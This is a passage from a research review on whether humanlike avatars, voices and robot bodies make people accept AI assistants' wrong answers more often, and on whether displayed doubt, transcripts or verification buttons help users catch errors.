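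The same participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy in general, but found specific information more credible when an AI agent delivered it. This reverses the usual pattern with humanlike advisers, where people often say they trust the adviser more but don't follow more of its advice.

An important limitation of these experiments is that participants only watched or listened. In real use, they could interrupt a voice assistant to ask what it meant, which might help them catch errors. But they might also feel more involved in the conversation and become less critical.

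### What a body adds to voice and wording

Two online studies from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health compared several humanlike features at once. *To trust or not to trust a human(-like) AI* (Reuter, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2025) used conjoint analysis to study the AI system's name, appearance, voice and communication style. In this method, people judge whole products that differ in several ways, and researchers work out how much each feature contributed to the judgments.

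Voice and communication style significantly affected how human the system seemed, and voice had a slightly stronger effect on how trustworthy it seemed. More humanlike versions of all four features made the system seem more trustworthy. Comparing features within one experiment is fairer than comparing them across separate experiments, but the ranking depends on which versions the researchers chose. If the voices range from robotic to natural while the pictures all look similar, voice will seem more important than appearance. Participants judged how trustworthy a system seemed, but had no wrong answers to accept or reject.

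Appearance may matter less when the wording is already humanlike. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism* varied both appearance and wording in health care assistants. Its measures included mindless anthropomorphism, which means finding an agent friendly and sociable without necessarily thinking of it as human. With machine-like wording, assistants that looked moderately humanlike scored higher on this measure than those that looked less humanlike (4.52 against 4.20), but with humanlike wording the two scored about the same. Today's language models nearly always sound humanlike, so changing how they look may have less effect than older research on stiffly scripted agents suggests.

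A moving face could still affect reliance more than a picture does. In the robot studies that Xu et al. combined, facial and movement cues had larger effects on presence and trust than social cues did overall. But Holbrook and colleagues, who provide the best behavioural evidence, found that people switched to a talking machine's answers about equally often whether or not the machine had a humanoid body.

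An assistant can seem to have a body even when users can't see one. In *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, Cheng, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had 24 people chat with a voice assistant for three minutes at a time. In some conversations, the voice seemed to come from a particular place in the room. In some, participants also heard the assistant's actions, such as typing on a laptop or picking up toy blocks.

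Both kinds of sound made people feel more strongly that the assistant was in the room with them. But the sounds of activity lowered participants' ratings of attention and message comprehension, and left a worse impression of the assistant, as one might expect, since someone who types while you talk doesn't seem to be listening. People can therefore feel more strongly that an assistant is present while feeling less that it is paying attention, and a single presence score would hide this. Participants chatted casually about subjects such as holidays and television shows, so they received no wrong advice to follow.

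Research on lying gives another reason to test an avatar's image separately from its voice. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* compares how well people tell true statements from lies when they read a transcript, hear a recording or watch a video. The hypothesis was that people would do worst with video, because earlier findings suggest that seeing a speaker can make them less accurate. An avatar might distract people from errors in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a liar knows the statement is false and may accidentally reveal it, while an avatar looks the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

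### How to separate the parts

The obvious experiment would compare text, voice, voice with a still face and voice with a moving face. It also needs a version with voice and a transcript, because going from text to voice alone both adds a speaker and takes away the page. Every version should give the same right and wrong answers in the same words, and participants should answer each question themselves first. This invented example shows what the results could reveal:

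| Version | Invented over-reliance rate | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 40% | – |
| Voice with transcript | 42% | Hearing a voice |
| Voice only | 48% | Losing the written answer |
| Voice with still face | 48% | Seeing a face |
| Voice with moving face | 50% | Gaze, gesture and other movement |

Over-reliance is 10 percentage points higher in the last row than in the first. Losing the written answer accounts for six of those points and the avatar's movement for two, so comparing only these rows would overstate the avatar's effect. Giving these users a transcript would remove most of the increase, while making the avatar less lifelike would barely reduce it.

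Each version should come in both neutral and warm wording, because the effects may not simply add up. A smiling face might add nothing to an assistant that already gushes, but make a dry one much more convincing. Or warm words from a blank face might seem false. Researchers can measure this as

interaction = (effect of movement with warm wording) − (effect of movement with neutral wording).

If the result is close to zero, movement has much the same effect whichever wording the assistant uses.

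Keeping the words identical makes the experiment less realistic, since voice assistants give shorter answers and may make more mistakes. A second experiment could compare the text and avatar versions of a real product as they are sold. That would show how much worse off its users are with the avatar, and the controlled experiment would show why.

Detecting small effects of gaze and gesture will require large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point rise from removing the written answer, the experiment would need about 1,100 independent decisions in each of the two versions compared. For the two-point rise from movement, it would need about 9,800. If each participant makes three usable decisions, the larger figure would require more than 3,000 people per version, and somewhat more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Most experiments on avatars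 so far have had fewer than 100 participants in total.

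## Which findings about avatars and robots do not carry over to AI assistants?

Findings about how present or trustworthy a figure seems poorly predict how often people will follow an AI assistant. People feel less presence with a computer-controlled partner than with a human one, but they rely on both about equally. People who distrust AI still take its financial advice. The extra influence a robot has when it is physically in the room may disappear when it is shown on a screen, and the effects of humanlike design may differ between countries. There is very little evidence about what happens after months of use.

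Without a direct test of language-model avatars, designers have to rely on studies of other partners, devices and situations, and may overestimate or underestimate an avatar's influence on users.

### From human partners to artificial ones

Research on human-driven avatars may not apply to embodied assistants, even when the two look identical. In 2015, Jesse Fox and colleagues combined 32 studies and found that a figure had more social influence when people thought it was controlled by a human rather than a computer.

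Jim Blascovich's threshold model of social influence, developed for virtual environments, predicts this result. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model separates deliberate responses from automatic ones. Under the model, when two figures behave equally realistically, people respond more strongly at the deliberate level to the one they believe is human, while their automatic reactions are the same. Accepting an answer is usually a deliberate choice, so the model implies that a face will have less influence when users know software is behind it.

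But "social influence" can include people's impressions, feelings, task performance and bodily reactions. Zhou and colleagues object to averaging these together, since a partner could affect some and not others. They reviewed 162 studies and analysed 23 kinds of response separately, using 468 effect sizes from 146 of the studies. Each study compared an artificial agent with a human in the same role who performed equally well.

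| Response to an agent compared with a human | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Helpful or generous behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Stated trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Trusting behaviour, including reliance | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
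| Social alignment, including taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |

People found the agents less present and less competent, but behaved as if they trusted them about as much. The behavioural results were about 13 times more likely if there was no difference in trust than if there was one. For stated trust, the results were only about three times more likely if there was no difference, so people may say they trust agents slightly less.

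Presence could still affect reliance. The presence results come from only nine studies, and Zhou and colleagues warn that they depend on how the analysis treats missing results. The effect could also be too small to detect. If each standard deviation of presence raised reliance by 0.3 standard deviations, the presence gap of 0.28 would lower reliance by only 0.08, which is well within the confidence interval for trusting behaviour.

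People shared less with agents in money games and made less effort to see things from the agent's perspective. If users care less about a machine's interests, they should also find it easier to tell it that it is wrong, so politeness may be a weaker reason for them to accept its wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which the human and artificial agents performed equally well, which limits what we can conclude from their analysis about current assistants. A language model can draw on more information than the human adviser it replaces and explain its reasons more fluently. In the text experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed a language model more often than they followed other participants. The studies in Zhou and colleagues' analysis also date from 2003 to 2024, so most of the agents in them were probably much less capable than today's.

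Evidence that a sales representative's avatar can win customers over with eye contact is not a good reason to expect the same from a company's AI avatar. However, an "AI" label on the screen does not guarantee that users will be careful.

### From robots in the room to figures on a screen

The best-known evidence that a robot's physical presence influences people comes from an experiment that Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues published in 2011. People moved books for a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They greeted and cooperated with the robot in both cases, but when it indicated that they should put books in the rubbish bin, an odd request, they were more likely to do so if the robot was in the room.

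The robot communicated by gesture, so people watching the video might have misread where it was pointing. The researchers tested this by adding cues to the video that made the direction clearer, and the physical robot still had the advantage.

Jamy Li surveyed 33 experiments in 2015 and found that robots were generally more persuasive and made a better impression in the room than on a screen. People responded to a filmed robot and an on-screen virtual character in much the same way. This suggests that sharing a room with the robot matters more than whether it has a physical body somewhere else.

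Physical robots had no such advantage in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, where students followed a projected robot as often as a physical one. The tasks may explain the difference. Refusing to throw away a book means refusing a robot in the room, whereas deciding which symbol was on a building is a question of fact. If so, physical presence should matter more for requests than for answers. This is a guess, since no single experiment seems to have compared the two.

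A physical body can also be a disadvantage for a robot. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated physical agents 0.67 standard deviations less competent than human partners, and virtual agents 0.23 less. Since people in the drone experiments followed the robot more when they thought it was intelligent, seeming less competent could reduce the benefit of being in the room. But the studies of physical and virtual agents also differed in other ways, including their tasks.

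Appearance could also explain part of the competence gap. Agents seemed 0.61 standard deviations less competent than human partners when the two looked different, but only 0.17 less, a non-significant difference, when they looked the same. A realistic avatar on a screen may therefore seem more capable than a mechanical robot, even if both run the same model.

Figures from robotics laboratories may overstate how often people will agree to an on-screen assistant's requests, such as a request to approve an unusual payment. But it would be a mistake to assume that putting an assistant on a screen protects users from accepting its wrong answers.

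### From headsets to phones

Augmented reality puts an assistant's instructions into the user's view of a real task. In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) studied what happens when those instructions are wrong. People wearing a headset worked with a juice-mixing machine while the software tracked their eyes.

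In the first study, half of the 36 participants had guidance from an accurate language model, and their trust in it was moderate and stayed steady from task to task. In the second study, 18 people received guidance that contained early errors. Their trust fell after the errors, then levelled off significantly lower than in the first study. Those who trusted the guidance more also followed more of its mistakes, performed worse and spent less effort checking.

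Rejc compared people using the same system, while experiments such as the one by Kulms and Kopp changed the adviser's design and found that trust and reliance did not change together. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. People who are inclined to trust an assistant may well follow it more often, but a design that raises everyone's trust rating by half a point won't necessarily raise everyone's reliance.

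It is also unclear whether trust causes over-reliance. Someone who spots an error will probably trust the system less and stop following it, while someone who misses the error has no reason to do either. Trust and over-reliance would then be correlated even if trust had no influence on what people did.

With 18 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so small studies that find a significant correlation tend to overestimate its strength. Rejc's result is a good reason to run a larger study, but it is not a good basis for predicting how much over-reliance will rise with trust.

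Moving from a headset to a phone changes several things at once. People wearing a headset often have their hands busy, and they see the instructions next to the parts they are about to touch. Phone users can pause the task and search for a second opinion, but they have to keep looking back and forth between the screen and the machine. Rejc found that people who felt more mental strain trusted the system less, especially when they had the model's guidance. A phone could raise or lower that strain, depending on the task.

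Both studies in the thesis used augmented reality, so they can't show which device leads to more over-reliance. The assistant also gave its guidance in a chat window, so the results cover wrong advice in a headset but don't measure the effect of a face or gesture.

Findings about presence don't carry over easily either. The virtual-reality health coach that Lim and colleagues tested appeared to sit in the same room as the user, which a face in a small window on a phone can't do to the same degree. A phone avatar would therefore probably feel less present than the coach did. Using the study to predict over-reliance would go well beyond the evidence, since the coach's users never had to reject a wrong answer.

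### From one country to another

The NIM experiment, in which eye contact with a robot adviser raised trust, took place entirely in the United States, so it did not test whether a similar design would have the same effect in Brazil or Japan. The best evidence on that question is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), which studied text chatbots without avatars.

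In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated it 3.98 out of 5 for human likeness on average. In the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, the average was 3.29. The same chatbot therefore seemed more human in some countries than in others, even before any changes meant to make it more humanlike.

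People also judged human likeness by practical details. When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 22.5% mentioned how fast it replied, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Adding an avatar can change the flow and speed of a conversation, since speech and animation often add a delay.

The second experiment had 2,400 participants, with 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied two sets of features:

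- **Design:** the humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied its reply speed, while the machine-like version had a robot emoji and a neutral style.
- **Sociability:** the sociable version was warm, showed empathy and asked personal follow-up questions, while the other stuck to facts.

Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. Across all six countries, they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations, p = .969). Each group had about 600 people, enough to rule out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations.

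Humanlike design may affect trust in opposite ways in different countries, which an average can hide. In Brazil, people reported more trust in chatbots with humanlike features. In Japan, people reported less trust in the chatbot that had the humanlike design but stuck to facts. That chatbot was not the warmest version, so the finding doesn't show that Japanese users dislike warmth.

Reactions in Japan are hard to predict from culture. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that Buddhist temples there have held funerals for Sony's robot dogs, which might suggest that people would welcome a humanlike machine. They propose that familiarity with such machines could instead have made Japanese participants quicker to notice when one seemed fake. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

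The differences between countries may be due to chance. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations but not a small one. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. Even if humanlike design had no effect, about five of these would be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers call their country results exploratory and warn against drawing firm conclusions about any one country.

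An avatar that doesn't increase over-reliance in a California test may still do so elsewhere, so that test alone wouldn't justify a worldwide release. It would also be premature to give Brazilians a colder assistant because of the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. Entrusting points to a chatbot after a chat about food is very different from accepting its wrong answer about a medicine. The researchers also acknowledge that voices and bodies might produce stronger reactions than text.

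### From distrust to behaviour

Many people say they would rather take advice from a human than from an AI. Research on financial advice casts doubt on whether this suspicion protects them from bad advice, and on whether an AI needs a friendly face to overcome it.

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), describes the procedure:

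1. Participants said whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI. Most chose a human.
2. They looked at an investment and decided how much to put in.
3. They received a recommendation from a human or an AI, chosen at random.
4. They made a final decision, which could win or lose them real money.

People moved towards the AI's recommendation about as much as towards the human adviser's. In one of the experiments, which also measured trust, people with less trust in AI were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less influenced when they got an AI one.

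*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) gives more detail on two experiments with 138 and 578 people, which were probably part of the same project. Participants made 32 investment decisions in one and 26 in the other. In the smaller experiment, participants moved on average a little less than halfway toward the recommendation (a weight of advice of 0.43).

Participants who strongly preferred human advisers gave more weight to human advice, and those who strongly preferred AI gave more weight to AI advice. But the average preference was 56.8 on a scale where 50 was neutral and 100 meant strongly preferring a human. Dislike of AI may have had little effect overall partly because most participants didn't feel strongly about it. People who strongly oppose AI might still be harder to persuade.

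Other research suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In a study described in the University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024), 3,600 people in the United States imagined getting advice about the stock market and were generally less willing to follow it if AI was involved. By contrast, Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people with money at stake followed ChatGPT's recommendations more than a financial professional's.

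People seem to judge a machine more harshly when they only imagine interacting with it. In studies where people read about an interaction, Zhou and colleagues found that agents scored 0.71 standard deviations below humans on qualities such as rapport and empathy. The gap disappeared when people interacted with their partner themselves. Surveys that ask whether people would trust a talking avatar may therefore be misleading.

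*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) included bad advice, whereas Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's advice was good. Participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. The share who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

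*How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (University of Bayreuth, 2026) reports on a study of 3,700 people. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants learned that a bank had provided it and had an interest in what they chose. Human advisers who earned money for persuading people were significantly less effective.

These figures give a rough idea of how good the chatbot's advice would have to be. If it promotes the better fund in a share q of conversations, then

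change in good choices ≈ 20 × q − 30 × (1 − q) percentage points.

A chatbot without a face would leave people worse off than no chatbot if it promoted the better fund less than about 60% of the time.

People can rate an adviser highly without being influenced by its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The models shared more facts and gave more reasons, but their advice did not detectably change how much people donated.

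A company that removes its avatar because users say they distrust it could find that they follow just as many wrong answers afterwards.

### From a first meeting to months of use

Most of these experiments covered a single meeting, not daily use. Some of a face's influence could fade with repeated use, as Heyselaar suggests for politeness towards computers, but familiarity could strengthen other effects.

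Research on robots and animated figures gives mixed evidence on whether their effect on people lasts. In 2009, Iolanda Leite and colleagues reported that a small group of children who played chess with a robotic cat over five weeks felt less of its social presence as time went on. But Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal found in 2008 that people trying to lose weight kept using a small robot coach for longer than similar software on a computer. A robot can therefore keep people's interest for weeks, although that doesn't mean they believe everything it tells them.

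In the most relevant long study, from 2005, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard asked 101 people to use an exercise programme every day for a month. Some had an animated adviser called Laura, who gestured and changed her expression. In one version, she also made small talk, showed empathy and tried to build a relationship. By the end, people who used that version liked and trusted Laura more than those whose Laura stuck to the task, but they did not exercise significantly more.

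The gap between trust and behaviour can therefore last at least a month. However, both versions of Laura had a body, so the study doesn't show what the body added. Exercise also takes far more effort than accepting an answer, so people who ignore an adviser's encouragement to walk might still believe what it tells them about their diet.

Language-model assistants are newer, and there is much less evidence about them. Jones and colleagues say it is unknown how people adjust to an adviser's accuracy over repeated natural conversations. Their participants had five conversations. Rejc's participants had three tasks, and their trust stopped falling after the early errors, but this was within a single experiment.

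A long-term user also has far more evidence about how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose someone asks ten questions a day and 5% of the answers are wrong, which is about 180 wrong answers in a year. If the user eventually discovers one in five of them, they will have found 36 errors, more than any participant could find in a short session. By then, their opinion of the assistant's face may hardly affect whether they accept its answers. But if they discover almost none of the errors, a year of answers that seemed correct could make them stop checking.

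Humanlike design could also do harm over time by leading people to use an assistant more. In the cross-national experiment, participants sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot than to the least humanlike one, though they did not entrust it with more points. Suppose the person in the example accepts half of all wrong answers, or about 91 a year. If an avatar leads them to ask 12 questions a day instead of 10, they will accept about 110 wrong answers a year, even though the share they accept is still half.

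More use also brings more right answers, so the extra errors aren't necessarily a net loss. But a company that tests its avatar in a half-hour session and finds no change in the over-reliance rate will miss this effect.

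## Can an avatar or its interface help users notice errors?

An avatar could help users notice errors if it looked doubtful whenever its answer was likely to be wrong. People read doubt fairly well from a human speaker's face and voice, and they can recognise some of it in an animated head. But typical avatar software animates the face from the sound of the speech, so the expression may not reflect how likely the answer is to be wrong. There is better evidence that buttons for checking an answer help users notice errors, though in one experiment only about half the people who had the option used it.

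### People show doubt, and others can see it

Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, filmed 20 Dutch adults answering 40 factual questions, such as who wrote *Faust*. The speakers then rated how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared answers with and without possible signs of doubt:

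| Sign of doubt | Speaker's certainty when present | When absent |
|---|---|---|
| Odd facial expression, such as pressed lips | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Delay before answering | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| "Uh" or "uhm" | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Eyebrow movement | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| High pitch at the end | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Twenty other adults watched clips of these speakers and rated how certain the speakers seemed. The average rating was 0.79 for answers the speakers had felt sure of and 0.32 for answers they had felt unsure of. The gap is large, but the clips came from the top and bottom of each speaker's own ratings, so mild doubt is probably harder to spot.

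Most of the information about how sure a speaker is comes from the voice. In *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues, 2003), 120 students rated how sure speakers seemed in similar clips, using a seven-point scale. The ratings of sure and unsure speakers differed by 2.22 points when students only heard them, 1.53 when they only saw them and 2.69 when they did both. Adding the face to the voice therefore widened the gap by about half a point. The silent clips also showed how long speakers waited before answering, so facial expression may have contributed less than these figures suggest.

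Even someone who could perfectly read doubt in a speaker's face would miss the errors that the speaker believed. In the 2005 study, speakers gave 129 wrong answers, and their average certainty for these was still 0.70, compared with 0.94 for right answers.

### Viewers can misread an animated face

In *Expressing Uncertainty with a Talking Head in a Multimodal Question-Answering System*, Marsi and van Rooden tested whether a computer-generated head could show doubt. Fifty people watched it give answers about repetitive strain injury and rated its certainty from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). To look certain, the head moved little, and it frowned or nodded when it gave new information. To look doubtful, it moved more, raised its eyebrows or turned from side to side.

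| Main movement | Rating when meant to look certain | Rating when meant to look doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 3.49 | 3.26 |
| Head | 3.54 | 2.65 |
| Both | 3.91 | 2.62 |

Viewers recognised certainty in all three versions, but they recognised doubt only in the versions with head movements. When the head relied on its eyebrows to show doubt, viewers thought it was fairly certain. Even when viewers recognised doubt, they rated the head only slightly below the middle of the scale.

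The experiment also asked people directly how certain the speaker was, which made the task easier than it would be in real use. Marsi and van Rooden point out that viewers might have seen surprise or agitation instead of uncertainty without this prompt. All the answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a doubtful face helps people reject wrong ones.

A simpler display may work better than a face. Marsi and van Rooden describe an unpublished experiment by Krahmer and colleagues in which 75 people judged answers from an imaginary medical system. Some answers expressed doubt in words, such as "I think", while others came with a picture of a thermometer showing the system's confidence. Doubtful wording lowered ratings of answer quality more than a low thermometer reading did. But people strongly disliked a thermometer that showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence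 in a right one.

### How software generates an avatar's expression

The avatar that Wang and colleagues compared with text chat shows how a typical system works:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1, wrote a reply to the user's message.
2. A text-to-speech program turned each sentence into sound.
3. Another program, Audio2Face, used the sound to generate lip and face movements.
4. A graphics engine applied those movements to a realistic human figure.

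None of the programs that produce an avatar's reply estimates whether the reply is true. The language model calculates probabilities for possible next words, but it passes only the chosen words to the speech program, which passes only the sound to the animation program. If the model writes a false sentence in a confident style, the voice and face will probably seem confident too.

The avatar might look hesitant if the model wrote "I'm not sure" and the speech program read it in a hesitant voice. But how confident the text sounds can depend on the designer's instructions. Wang and colleagues told their model to play a man with no expert knowledge of survival who was "fairly confident" in his intuition. The model's confidence was part of this role, so users could not use it to judge whether the advice was right.

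The system also began speaking as soon as the first sentence was ready. This avoids a long wait, but the avatar can't look doubtful about errors in sentences the model hasn't generated yet.

Other avatars, such as Meta's Muse, match their expressions to the tone of the conversation. These expressions are no better a guide to accuracy, since a cheerful conversation can include a wrong drug dose.

### What a more honest face would need

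To make an avatar's face informative, designers would need to add an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. The estimate should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of answers given 70% confidence are right. Another program would then turn low confidence into a pause, a glance away or a tilt of the head. Designers would also have to check that users read these signals correctly.

Cohen and Horvitz (2014), with colleagues at Microsoft Research, developed something similar for an embodied assistant. Their system represented the level and causes of its uncertainty, then chose words and movements to express them. But this uncertainty was about people and the system's surroundings, not about whether an answer was true.

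The confidence estimate itself could be wrong. Marsi and van Rooden warned that the question-answering systems of their time often couldn't detect when they lacked an answer. Today's models are very different, but the danger is the same. If a system assigns high confidence to a false answer, a face that accurately displays that confidence will make the answer more convincing.

Users could also mistake an ordinary delay for doubt. In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents*, the way an avatar filled a delay had no significant effect on how assured it seemed. This result is reassuring for designers who want to hide delays, but it also suggests that users may miss a pause meant as a warning.

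Even people's pauses can mean more than one thing. Krahmer and Swerts found that speakers who said "uh" before admitting they didn't know were more likely to think they would recognise the answer (0.71 against 0.37). They were probably still searching their memory. An avatar that hesitates before declining to answer could therefore give users the impression that it nearly knows the answer.

Users also need some way to act on the warning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. The scores didn't improve people's decisions, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

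### A doubtful robot lost support for its right answers

González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, tested displays of doubt with 40 Swedish high-school students. Each student answered eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits, heard a Furhat robot argue for its own answer, and then gave a final answer. The robot was right on six questions and wrong on two. It followed a script and did not use a language model.

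When the robot was wrong and the student's first answer was right, the student switched to the wrong answer in 34 of 45 cases, an over-reliance rate of 76%, even though these were the easiest questions. When the robot was right and the student's first answer was wrong, the student switched in 83 of 94 cases (88%).

On four of the questions it got right, the robot's behaviour varied. These are the results when students first disagreed with it:

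| Robot's behaviour | Students who switched to its right answer |
|---|---|
| Certain: direct gaze, slow nods, faster speech, firm wording | 94.4% |
| Neutral | 82.6% |
| Uncertain: pauses, tilted head, slower speech, hesitant wording | 71.4% |

Showing doubt therefore seems to make people less likely to follow advice, but in this experiment it made students reject more right answers. The robot always behaved neutrally when it was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether doubt would have protected students from its mistakes. It also can't show how much the face contributed, because the robot's wording and voice changed too.

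The figures are also imprecise because they come from only 55 disagreements (17 of 18, 19 of 23 and 10 of 14). González-Oliveras and colleagues report a significant difference between the certain and uncertain versions (p = .001), using a model that accounts for ability and difficulty, but a simple test of the counts gives p ≈ .14.

The results still allow a rough estimate of how much an informative face could help. In the thermometer experiment, the system showed low confidence in five of its seven wrong answers and two of its 13 right ones. Suppose an avatar looks uncertain equally often and looks certain the rest of the time. If people respond to it as the students did, and can't otherwise tell right advice from wrong, then

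discernment = (94.4 − 71.4) × (5/7 − 2/13) ≈ 13 percentage points.

Users would accept about 91% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, compared with 83% of both with a neutral avatar. The face would help mainly by making users accept more right answers. Over-reliance would fall by only about five points.

### Checking helps people who do it

Another approach is to give users an easy way to check an answer. The experiment by Liao and Sundar, which found that people trusted false health information more from a chattier assistant, also compared four versions of the interface:

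- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that users could click to check the answer
- a button that they had to click before continuing.

According to McVerry, nearly half of the participants checked the answer when checking was optional. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked a button, and the warning icon alone did not lower it. People who checked were also less likely to accept the false claims.

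Some of the people who chose to click the button may already have been suspicious, so it may not have caused all their doubts. The compulsory button avoids this problem but would be tiresome in daily use. Because every answer was false, a button that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful.

Users who check a chatbot's answers don't necessarily check the ones that are wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, the experiment on warm and neutral chatbots, 82 of the 199 participants consulted websites or other non-AI sources for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to consult these sources when the chatbot was wrong (p = .922). They consulted them more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, and much less often if they generally trusted chatbots.

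Visiting more non-AI sources didn't predict better accuracy either (p = .663). The researchers deliberately chose questions with misleading search results, so checking would probably help more with ordinary questions. But participants knew that a browser extension was recording the pages they visited, which may have made them check more than usual.

Links to sources are useful only if people open them. The chatbot's own links made up 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer. A talking avatar that names an impressive source could make a wrong answer more convincing to users who don't check the source.

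### Transcripts and warnings

A transcript would make a spoken answer easier to check, but the evidence that it reduces over-reliance is indirect. Anderl and colleagues compared listening with reading but didn't test speech and text together. The museum experiment added subtitles to a voice but included no deliberate errors for people to notice.

Designers could also use the text to show which parts of an answer are doubtful. *Mixing Modes* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) describes two prototypes that combine speech, text and charts to communicate uncertainty in data. An avatar could similarly say "the usual dose is five milligrams" while the transcript highlights the number as uncertain. This would be more precise than a worried expression, which doesn't show whether the drug, the number or the unit is in doubt.

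General warnings are easier to add, but they can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones if the assistant says "I can make mistakes" before every answer. Such a warning might make people check more often, but a similar one didn't stop people from deferring to the robot that Holbrook and colleagues tested.

Hedging can also fail to help users notice errors when it doesn't match how likely an answer is to be right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reviews earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but didn't make their own answers more accurate.
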